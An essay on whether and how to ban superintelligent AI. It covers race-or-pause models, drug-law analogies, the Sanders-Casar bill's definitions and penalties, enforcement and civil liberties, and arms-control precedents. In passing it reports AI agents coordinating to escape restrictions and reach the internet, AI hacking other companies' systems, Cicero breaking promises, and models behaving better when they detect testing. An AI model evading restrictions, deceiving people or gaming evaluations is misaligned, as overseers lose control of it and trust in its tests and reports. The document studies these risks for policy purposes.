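A country that is behind has an extra reason to take risks. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two countries that each choose to race or to pause. (Two members of the team are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.) Pausing lets a country win later without danger, while a win by a racing country carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. When the countries are evenly matched and the winner takes everything, the formulas for the case of low technical uncertainty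 give these results:

| How bad catastrophe is, compared with how good a safe victory is | What the countries do |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.6 times | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 times | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause |
| More than 8.9 times | Both pause, whatever the other does |

The outcome changes when one country is far ahead. Suppose the leader would win nine times out of ten if both countries made the same choice, and catastrophe is twice as bad as victory is good. The leader then does best to pause, but its rival does best to race. Racing while the leader pauses raises the rival's chance of winning from 10 to 33 per cent, with a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues also expect that adding more countries would make a pause harder to sustain.

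They argue that governments increasingly see the danger, citing open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several countries have founded since 2023. These are decent evidence of growing concern in Western countries, but much weaker evidence of what the Chinese leadership thinks, which would matter as much.

### Rivals who expect to stay in control

Scher's argument applies only to superintelligence that its maker can't control. Scher and colleagues accept that a superintelligence its owner could control might give that owner unrivalled economic, military or technological power. A government that trusts its own engineers to control superintelligence could therefore see it much as it sees a nuclear weapon. If the government also thinks its rival is careless, fear of catastrophe gives it another reason to build superintelligence first.

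Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence would bring decisive military superiority, other powers might go to war to prevent a rival from getting it. Even a government that is sure it can control its AI would then have a reason not to race. The threat of war deters only if the other powers can discover the project in time and are willing to fight over it.

Bostrom gives an example of people who might knowingly risk destroying themselves. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not. Bostrom suggests that if they had shown a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, and settling the matter had required ten more years of study, the leaders of the American bomb project might have gone ahead anyway, for fear that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first. Such calculations can also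 be wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 6 megatons, with an upper limit of 8, but it yielded 15.

Progress in safety research could even make cheating more attractive. Suppose that researchers reduce the risk of catastrophe from 30 to 8 per cent during a ban. A government that considers catastrophe nine times as bad as victory is good would now expect to gain from cheating, because the risk is below its 10 per cent threshold. Most supporters of a ban would still consider an 8 per cent chance of killing everyone far too high. The agreement would then have to rely on inspections and penalties, because fear of catastrophe would no longer deter that government.

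### Making it pay less to cheat first

Faster detection would reduce the advantage of cheating first. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares agreements that only verify how countries use their chips with agreements that build restrictions into the chips. If a country breaks a verification-only agreement, its rivals can resume their own work quickly, so it gains a smaller lead. With built-in restrictions, a country that had secretly learned to bypass them could pull ahead while the others were still unlocking their chips. If verification worked almost in real time, a cheating country might have only hours to do something decisive.

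A threat by other governments to resume their own AI work could deter a government that wants to build advanced AI first, but carrying out the threat would restart the race that the ban was meant to prevent. Police can arrest a drug dealer after a sale and still protect later customers, but any penalty for building a lethal superintelligence would have to take effect before the project was finished.

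Abraham and colleagues find that restraint is easier to sustain when the decisive breakthrough seems far away and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime, because a country that cheats stands to lose more years of those benefits. Early agreements should therefore be more stable, although governments may be less worried at that stage.

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Neither agreement bans the development of superintelligence.

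## Can a law define the banned AI, and what would enforcing it cost?

Inspectors can't check whether a company or a country is obeying a ban until the law specifies what it forbids. Specifying this has long been difficult for drug lawmakers, because a chemist can slightly alter a banned molecule to produce a substance that no law mentions.

### How drug law draws lines

The US Controlled Substances Act of 1970 works mainly by naming substances. It sorts them into five schedules by medical use and potential for abuse. Schedule I holds drugs such as heroin and LSD, which the government considers prone to abuse and without accepted medical use. Doctors can use drugs from the other schedules, including fentanyl and cocaine. Companies that make or distribute these drugs, and scientists who study them, must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The law can therefore allow a hospital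 to keep fentanyl while making it a serious crime for someone without authorization to have it.

A law that lists banned drugs by name lets sellers check what is illegal and laboratories identify a banned powder, but it covers only drugs that officials already know about. In March 2011 the DEA used emergency powers to ban five synthetic cannabinoids, laboratory-made chemicals that imitate cannabis, which shops were selling under names such as Spice. Sellers switched to others, and in July 2012 Congress banned whole families of related chemicals. Two of the next popular products, UR-144 and XLR11, had structures outside those families, so the DEA had to ban them separately in May 2013. The hundreds of new substances that UNODC counts on the market suggest that chemists are still introducing drugs before governments can ban them.

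Congress had tried a more general rule in 1986. The Federal Analogue Act treats an unlisted substance as a Schedule I drug if it is meant for human consumption and is "substantially similar" to a Schedule I or II drug. Most courts take this to mean similar in both structure and effect. Sellers responded by labelling their packets "not for human consumption" and calling the contents bath salts or incense. Chemists also have no agreed way to measure similarity. In 1992 a federal judge in Colorado dismissed charges over the drug AET, partly because experts disagreed about whether its structure resembled that of a banned drug. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that a seller knew the substance was illegal, or knew the features that made it an analogue.

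The United Kingdom went further with its Psychoactive Substances Act 2016, which forbids the supply of almost anything that alters a person's mental state by stimulating or depressing the nervous system. It exempts alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food and medicines. Chemists can't escape this definition by inventing a new molecule, but it still leaves some cases unclear. Shortly before the law took effect, the government's advisers concluded that it did not cover poppers, a drug that people inhale in nightclubs, because poppers widen the blood vessels and affect the brain only indirectly.

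### Three ways to define the banned AI

A law against advanced AI could set a limit on computing power, list forbidden abilities, or forbid any system capable of a particular outcome.

| What the law forbids | Closest rule in drug law | Dangerous systems it could miss | Harmless systems it could catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with more than a set number of operations | Penalties that depend on weight | Small models built with better methods | Large models for narrow scientific work |
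| Any ability on a list | Lists of drugs and their analogues | Systems with an ability that nobody listed or that tests fail to reveal | Ordinary tools with a weak form of the ability |
| Being able to cause a forbidden outcome, such as overpowering humanity | The British ban on psychoactive effects | Systems whose danger nobody can prove in advance | Systems whose abilities officials overestimate |

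Computing power is the easiest of these to measure. Before a training run starts, developers know roughly how many operations it will take, so they can tell whether they need permission. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A 2025 California law places extra duties on developers of models above 10^26, but neither law bans such models.

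But an easily measured quantity can be a poor guide to harm. A 1986 US law set the same five-year minimum sentence for dealing 5 grams of crack cocaine as for 500 grams of powder cocaine, although crack is made from the powder. Courts could easily weigh the drugs, but in 2010 Congress decided that the difference was far too large and cut the ratio from 100:1 to about 18:1.

A regulator would also have to keep lowering a compute limit as training methods improve, much as the DEA keeps adding drugs to its schedules. ControlAI cites an estimate by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, may have cost about $43,000 to train, while an equivalent model now costs about $73. Part of that saving comes from cheaper chips, which would not affect a limit on operations, but better methods would weaken the limit by reducing the operations needed. If methods improved 3-fold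 each year, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take about 4 × 10^23 in three years.

A law that lists banned abilities comes closer to what people fear, but someone has to test for each ability, and a model that can't complete a hacking test may be able to with better instructions or extra software. Tests can also flag harmless models. Suppose a regulator examines 1,000 models, of which five are dangerous, with a test that catches all five but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. It would flag about 25 models, about 20 of them harmless. A more lenient test would flag fewer harmless models but might miss a dangerous one.

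A definition based on a forbidden outcome is the hardest to apply, because a prosecutor can't wait for a system to overpower humanity and must prove beforehand that it could. A definition based on human ability is not much easier, because the result depends on which tasks the regulator lists. A system that beats people at 60 of 100 listed tasks exceeds human performance in most of them, but if the regulator adds 30 physical tasks that the system can't do, its share falls to 46 per cent. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced his ban, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as a human. If the maker is unsure whether its own model has reached human level, a jury would struggle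 to decide whether another model had exceeded that level.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar's bill combines all three kinds of definition. It would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence, defined as a system that outperforms human cognition in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. As Stan reports, it would also pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would start immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’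 ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

Sanders and Casar's 3 September summary of their plan, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI able to "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and included systems that somebody could easily modify to do so. The definition in the bill they introduced in Congress on 23 September dropped "match" and requires a system to exceed human performance. The earlier wording would have covered human-level AI, perhaps including Astra if Brockman was right about it.

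A separate ban covers systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which the bill defines as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six. Five of them, as Reason and Roll Call describe them, are the capacity to:

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research
- get round restrictions to hack into computers
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
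- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

When the sponsors first announced the bill, they also mentioned "subverting shutdown commands" as a dangerous ability. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one trait from the list, even for internal company use.

People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which the technology news site MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution and the loss of the company's charter. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so prosecutors could convict someone who ignored a serious risk of breaking the law. Prosecutors have to prove more than recklessness against a seller of bath salts under the *McFadden* ruling.

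The bill, S. 5493, has been introduced but not passed. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote before the November elections that the bill faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress. The sponsors would have to reintroduce it after that Congress ends in early January 2027. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" for the new Congress that would cover only recursive self-improvement and might attract some Republicans. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports that British lawmakers have their own bill against superintelligence.

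### The critics and the sponsors

Del Schlangen argues in Reason that the Act would outlaw AI already in use. The sponsors wrote in their press release that today's models can hack into computers and can "automate research to build smarter AI". The bill lists both abilities as forbidden traits, so by the sponsors' account the leading companies' current products would be illegal. Schlangen also notes that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it, although Casar pointed to the bill when an interviewer asked how a ban on recursive self-improvement would work.

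A court could read the first trait narrowly, as covering only systems that automate the whole process of AI research. But the phrase "or greatly accelerate" would still cover a tool that made human researchers much faster, and the bill gives no figure for "greatly". The trait of deceiving humans could cover even more systems. *AI deception* (Park et al., 2024) describes how Cicero, Meta's program for playing the board game Diplomacy, made promises to human players and broke them. Cicero was tiny by current standards, and nobody thinks it will lead to superintelligence. A ban on any system that deceives people might still cover it, unless the bill's general phrase about what "could lead to" superintelligence limits the list of traits.

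Casar says that the bill would not pause all AI, and he is enthusiastic about medical breakthroughs. That is compatible with Schlangen's reading, since a program that only examines X-rays has none of the traits. Congress could probably fix the drafting problem by setting a minimum level for each trait, or by applying the list only to models above the compute limit. Either change would exempt some systems that the present wording covers, which the sponsors may not want because they already consider today's leading models dangerous.

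Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, argues in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) that a permanent, unilateral ban on research into superhuman AI would guarantee that the United States fell behind. He supports a new AI agency and could accept a pause of several years. He also calls the plan naive about how hard it is to measure AI abilities and says it neglects the harm AI does now. He wrote this on 3 September, before the bill's text appeared.

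He prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. It would let developers build more powerful general systems once they had shown an independent authority, with high assurance, that they could control them. Lifting the Act's ban would take a vote of Congress, which rarely moves quickly, but under Aguirre's wording an agency could approve a system as soon as the evidence was good enough.

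Drug law has such a procedure. In June 2018 US regulators approved Epidiolex, an epilepsy medicine made from a cannabis compound, and three months later the DEA moved the medicine from Schedule I to Schedule V, the least restrictive schedule. But scientists have long complained that the rules for Schedule I drugs make it hard to do the studies that would justify moving a drug to a lower schedule. Aguirre's rule would have the same weakness if researchers needed to work with powerful systems to learn how to control them.

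The sponsors argue that the companies have admitted they are losing control of advanced AI, which Casar calls "less regulated than the average food truck". Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their AI had broken into other companies' systems. It also says that in July more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get round their restrictions, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. All three companies had promised to stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind, but the sponsors say that none has taken meaningful steps to keep that promise.

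Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, in support of the bill. Scholz, speaking personally, thinks the present course will most likely lead to "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

These incidents are good evidence that voluntary promises are not enough, but not that a permanent ban is better than compulsory inspection, which would also address them. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns on the same risks, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but said that "a more measured approach" was necessary.

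### Banning superintelligence but not data centres

In March 2026 Sanders had introduced a different bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. ControlAI opposes that kind of measure but thinks any country would be wise to ban superintelligence, even if no other country does. In its view, a system that nobody can control threatens the government of the country that builds it, so a country gives up nothing by refusing to build one.

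Data centres and existing models are different, because armies, scientists and programmers use them. ControlAI calls them "precursors" and would restrict them only through conditional international agreements. If only one country stopped building data centres, it would lose military and economic strength, while its companies could still develop AI by improving their methods, using their existing data centres or building new ones abroad.

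By this reasoning, the Act's ban on precursor traits is also a one-sided sacrifice, because it would take hacking and research tools away from American companies and leave Chinese companies free to build them. The Act would direct the new department and the State Department to seek international agreements, but the American ban would take effect whether or not any were reached. ControlAI's position depends on distinguishing superintelligence from its precursors, and the list of six traits is an attempt to address the danger that a company will go from precursors to superintelligence before anyone notices.

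A related objection is that most people want advanced AI but not narcotics, so banning the best models would deprive programmers, doctors and students of a tool they use for lawful work. But some narcotics have lawful uses too. Hospitals need morphine and fentanyl, so the law controls who may have them. Such rules are harder to write for a general-purpose model, because the same person can use it both to repair software and to break into a computer.

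Supporters of a ban can answer that the public wants today's tools and not superintelligence. A 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute found that 64 per cent of Americans thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe, or should never be developed. But the institute campaigns for a ban, and people answering a poll don't have to give anything up. Demand could be quite different if the law stopped a company from offering a slightly more capable model that was better at treating cancer.

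### Who would be watched, searched and jailed

The cost to civil liberties depends mostly on how small a computer the law has to reach.

| | Ban on large training runs | Ban that reaches home computers |
|---|---|---|
| Watched | Chip makers, data centres and their biggest customers | Also people who buy powerful home computers or download models |
| Searched | Industrial sites and company records | Also homes, laptops and private messages |
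| Jailed | Executives, engineers and chip smugglers | Also hobbyists and students who keep a forbidden file |

Supporters reply to fears of a police state by pointing to the first column. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, performing 10^25 operations in three months would take about 1,300 H100s, which would cost more than $50 million at $40,000 each. Someone with eight H100s would need 40 years, and someone with a gaming computer a tenth as fast as one H100 would need over 3,000. Enforcing a law against training runs of that size would therefore not require monitoring what people do at home.

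Enforcement could also be fairly cheap. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American reactors and other civilian uses of nuclear material, spends roughly $1 billion a year and recovers most of it in fees from the companies it regulates. American governments spent about 40 times as much per year on drug control in the late 2000s. Inspecting AI sites might cost more than inspecting reactors, since software is easier to disguise, but inspectors would still have a limited number of large buildings to check.

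American courts also treat businesses and homes very differently. The Supreme Court has allowed officials to inspect gun dealers and junkyards without a warrant because their owners chose to enter a closely regulated trade. But in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), it ruled that federal agents needed a warrant before pointing a thermal camera at a house to look for heat from lamps used to grow cannabis. The government could use a satellite to look for heat from a suspected data centre, but checking for heat house by house would be much harder.

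Even a narrow ban could spread to smaller computers, though. If training efficiency improved 3-fold each year, then in a little over three years, eight H100s could match today's 10^25-operation models with one year of training. With a 10-fold annual improvement, they could do so in about a year and a half. As more dangerous models also came within reach of small machines, the government would have to accept more risk, slow research into training efficiency or start monitoring smaller computers. The claim that ordinary users would be left alone is therefore much more likely to hold for the first few years of a ban than for the decades some supporters want.

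The Act's ban on possession could apply to a very large number of people. Meta said in March 2025 that people had downloaded its open Llama models a billion times. Many of those downloads were repeats, and old Llama models are not good at hacking. But if a popular open-weight model turned out to have one of the six traits, anyone who kept a copy could be breaking the law. Prosecutors would probably ignore most of these people, as police ignored most people who drank in the 1920s, but officials could still use the law against whomever they chose. Congress could avoid this by limiting the offence to companies, or to people who train or distribute such models.

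Enforcement powers can also outlast the ban that prompted them. In *Carroll v. United States* (1925), a case about bootleggers, the Supreme Court let police search a car without a warrant if they had good reason to think it held illegal goods. Prohibition ended eight years later, but the rule still applies to all drivers. In 1928, the court allowed federal agents to tap a Seattle bootlegger's telephone lines without a warrant, a decision it did not overturn until 1967. Powers to monitor chips or question researchers could last as long, and a government might use them for other purposes.

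### Baptists and bootleggers

The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that laws against selling alcohol on Sundays had two kinds of supporters. Baptists wanted the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers wanted them because their legal competitors had to close for a day. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, applied the idea to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). In his account, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI could destroy humanity. The bootleggers are company heads who hope that regulation will protect them from start-ups and from free, open models. Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually get what they want. His example is banking reform after the 2008 financial crisis, which he says left the biggest banks bigger.

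The pattern does occur in drug policy. In 2016 Insys Therapeutics, which sold a fentanyl spray and was developing a synthetic version of a cannabis compound, gave $500,000 to the campaign against legalising cannabis in Arizona. Voters narrowly rejected legalisation.

AI companies could profit from regulation in a similar way. If a charter costs $20 million in lawyers, tests and paperwork, it takes 40 per cent of the funds of a start-up with $50 million but a negligible share of a large company's. The 10^25 threshold limits this effect, since a start-up that trains small models would not need a charter. A pause could also help the leading companies by protecting their existing models from newer rivals, and the threshold would not prevent that.

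A permanent ban is less attractive to these companies than a licence, because they have raised enormous sums on the promise of much more capable AI and the Act would forbid them to build it. Their leaders also disagree with each other. Cappelletti lists Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk among the tech leaders who disagree with President Trump's resistance to greater oversight, while Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has argued for distributing superintelligence widely. Meta would benefit if regulation simply favoured the largest companies, so Zuckerberg's position suggests that it doesn't.

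Andreessen has money at stake too, because regulation could reduce the value of his firm's investments. Whether superintelligence is dangerous doesn't depend on his interests or Altman's. The bootlegger argument is more useful for drafting the law. For instance, it gives drafters a reason to ask who would write the tests, who would pay for them, and whether companies that already had powerful models could keep selling them during a pause.

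### Approval before sale

American medicines law offers a model that is stricter than a warning label but less strict than a ban. In 1937 more than 100 people died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, an antibiotic that its maker had dissolved in a poisonous solvent and sold untested. Congress responded the next year by requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe, Congress also required evidence that drugs worked.

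Under this system the company has to prove its case, so the government doesn't have to define every dangerous molecule in advance. Applying it to AI would avoid much of the trouble with lists of traits, but it would also cause delay. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year fell by more than half after the 1962 law, though other researchers have pointed out that the decline began earlier and that many of the missing drugs may have been useless.

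Several American proposals borrow parts of this approach. The Act would require approval before deployment for advanced AI that falls short of superintelligence. According to *S. 2938* on the bill tracker Legisletter, Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 bill would make developers of the most powerful models submit them for federal testing or pay at least $1 million a day. The testers would give each company a formal report on the risks they found and help Congress judge whether such systems could reach superintelligence or escape human control, according to the text on Congress.wiki. The bill would thus collect evidence first and leave the question of a ban for later. A much milder bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, came out on the same day as Sanders's announcement. It would have a federal agency write guidelines for using AI agents safely, but the news site Common Dreams notes that companies could ignore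 them.

Approval before sale works for medicines partly because an untested pill in a laboratory harms nobody. Companies can try it on a few dozen volunteers, then a few hundred, and stop if something goes wrong. An AI system could do damage while its developer was still training or testing it, as the sponsors' account of the OpenAI agents suggests. A regulator would therefore have to approve the system before training, when it did not yet exist, as well as before sale. Tests may also be less reliable for AI than for medicines, because a model could behave better when it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

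### Limiting harm without a ban

Drug policy also includes measures that make drug use less deadly without trying to stop it. Needle exchanges give users clean syringes, and the medicine naloxone lets bystanders reverse opioid overdoses. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention associates needle exchanges with roughly 50 per cent fewer new HIV and hepatitis C infections.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a comparable case for AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, and doubt that it will suddenly escape human control. They argue that keeping powerful AI in a few hands will become harder to enforce as AI gets cheaper to build, would concentrate power, and would leave society badly exposed if one of the few protected systems failed or leaked. They favour resilience, the ability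 to withstand and recover from harm. To stop fraudulent emails, for example, they would rely more on email filters and web browsers than on AI models that refuse to write them, since a harmless-looking request can produce the same text. They also want protection for whistleblowers and better reporting of accidents.

Resilience is a strong policy for harms that come one at a time and leave most people able to respond, as when banks survive individual frauds and learn from them. Resilience offers much less if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, because nobody would be left to recover from the first failure. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think that danger is realistic enough to justify restricting AI now, so their disagreement with supporters of a ban is more about what AI will be able to do than about policy.

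A government can pursue both policies, as countries do when they ban heroin and pay for clean needles. But a badly written ban makes this harder. Many American states made it a crime to hand out drug equipment, and volunteers who ran early needle exchanges risked arrest. The Act bans possession of any system with a forbidden trait, so a security researcher could also risk arrest for keeping a model that can hack, even if they use it to find and repair the weaknesses it exploits. The DEA registers scientists to work with heroin, and the new department would need to license security researchers in a similar way.

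## Which bans on technology have held, and why?

A ban on superintelligence would first have to control a few companies and governments rather than millions of drug users or readers, so international agreements on weapons, chemicals and biotechnology may be a better guide. Their record is mixed. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) point out that rivals usually compete over weapons without agreed limits, and argue that limits last when states want them and can make them work. In deciding whether they want limits, states weigh a weapon's military value against how cruel or destabilising it seems. Agreements are easier to keep if the terms are clear, states can check on each other, and only a few states have to take part.

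### Nuclear weapons

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear powers and forbids every other member to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, those members may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measure stocks of uranium and plutonium, seal containers, install cameras and visit sites.

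Iraq, Libya and North Korea all worked on bombs in secret while they were members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. India, Pakistan and Israel built theirs without ever joining. Scher and colleagues note that the treaty still usually gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states down. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear states in the 1970s, and there are nine today. We can't tell from his fear what would have happened without the treaty, but several countries that could have built a bomb, such as Sweden, gave up the idea as the treaty took shape.

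The main obstacle to building a nuclear bomb is getting the plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only large, specialised plants can make. American military protection also gave allies such as West Germany and Japan less reason to want a bomb of their own.

The superpowers also shared an interest in stopping the bomb from spreading. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One contrasts the NPT with the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected that plan as an attempt to preserve America's lead. The NPT became possible only once both superpowers wanted to stop the spread and each could destroy the other. China might similarly reject an AI agreement that preserved an American lead. Scher and colleagues list giving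 up that lead among the drawbacks of their draft agreement.

The treaty is now under heavy strain. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that the IAEA has not been able to check Iran's most highly enriched uranium since Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Inspectors should normally verify this material every month. The stockpile was 440.9 kilograms, enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency also doesn't know the exact location of one enrichment plant, which inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began. Israel and the United States attacked Iran again in February 2026, and in November Iran said talks on inspections could not go ahead while it was under threat.

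*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites the June 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear programme as a precedent for enforcing an AI ban. The strikes wrecked much of the programme, but they also left inspectors unable to monitor the uranium. An attack on a data centre could similarly make the surviving chips harder to track if the owner moved them to hidden sites.

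In May 2026, members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) failed to agree on a statement at their review conference for the third time in a row, partly because of a dispute between Iran and the United States. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the conference president called the failure "disastrous", but members still voiced general support for the treaty.

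### Chemical weapons

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of poison gas in war. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also bans making and keeping it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects factories, and a member that suspects another of cheating can demand an inspection at short notice. The organisation has watched members destroy all the stockpiles they declared, more than 70,000 tonnes. The United States destroyed the last of its weapons in July 2023.

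Syria is the worst known violator of the Chemical Weapons Convention. It joined in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later found that its forces had kept using sarin and chlorine. Since Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, inspectors have been looking for what it hid. Britain also blames Russia for the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) observes that even the most successful bans have failed to stop rogue regimes and terrorists. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) nevertheless treats the nuclear and chemical agreements as the strongest precedents for AI, because both have binding rules and inspectors.

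The ban on poison gas held partly because people found gas morally repugnant and partly because it was a poor weapon. *What does it take to ban a thing?*, a forum post on past bans, quotes a Politico account that stresses the role of military value. Soldiers in the First World War soon had masks, and the wind sometimes blew gas back over the troops who had released it. Gas killed about 91,000 soldiers, roughly 1 per cent of the military dead.

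That account explains why armies with good masks gave up gas, but it explains some other cases of restraint less well. By the Second World War, Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked and didn't use them in battle, apparently in part because it expected the Allies to retaliate with gas. In the 1980s, Iraq used gas to considerable effect against Iranian troops, who had poor protection and did little to retaliate in kind. Scharre and Lamberth argue that fear of reprisal restrains armies in wartime far more than international disapproval does.

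### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and bans developing, making and stockpiling germ weapons. It has no inspectors, which is common among arms control agreements. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts only two major non-nuclear agreements since the Second World War that required verification: the chemical weapons ban and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that its members have since abandoned.

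The Soviet Union helped write the biological convention and broke it almost at once. In the mid-1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that claimed to make vaccines and medicines. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments were suspicious but got their first detailed inside account only in 1989, when a Biopreparat director, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

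This counts against the argument that a big secret AI project would soon leak. For about 15 years, a closed state hid a programme with far more staff than any AI company's research team, even after an accident that killed dozens of people. A large data centre is easier to spot from the air than a weapons laboratory inside a vaccine plant, but satellite images can't show what its chips are computing.

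The ban did better where governments had little use for germ weapons. The United States had little use for them because they were unpredictable, it already had nuclear weapons, and cheap weapons of mass killing would mainly have helped poorer countries. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, before the treaty existed. Talks on adding inspections to the treaty collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, and the American government has since accused Russia and North Korea of running offensive programmes. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) compares this with the difficulty of checking military AI and warns that agreements without credible checks may add little security.

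### Ozone-destroying chemicals

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. It later phased out other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations has joined. Governments report what they produce and trade, members restrict trade with outsiders, and a fund helps poorer countries pay for the change.

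A black market appeared in the 1990s, when smugglers brought cheap CFCs into the United States. A more serious violation began around 2013, when emissions of CFC-11 started to rise although reported production was close to zero. Scientists used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, where factories were using it to make insulating foam. Chinese officials cracked down, and emissions had fallen by 2019. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover to its 1980 level by about 2040, and over Antarctica by about 2066.

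Companies gave up CFCs once they had substitutes to sell. According to an account quoted in the forum post on past bans, 18 companies made most of the world's CFCs in the early 1980s. The American company DuPont made about a quarter, but CFCs were only 3 per cent of its sales. American business opposed a ban until DuPont had developed alternatives in 1986, and the United States then led the push for one. European governments resisted a ban until their own companies had substitutes.

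Scher roughly guesses that the AI industry is about 30 times larger than the CFC industry was. Scher also contrasts a CFC market of about $10 billion with Nvidia's stock-market value of $4 trillion, but this exaggerates the gap because it compares sales with the value of a company. A hidden training run would also be harder to detect, because it gives off only heat, whereas anyone with the right instruments can detect illegal CFCs in the air.

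### Cloned and gene-edited babies

No global treaty forbids human cloning or heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in ways that its descendants can inherit. The United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against cloning in 2005. Most bans are national laws. In 2020 the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues counted 75 countries that prohibited starting a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo, five of them with exceptions. Enforcement depends on medical regulators and hospitals, since no international body inspects fertility clinics.

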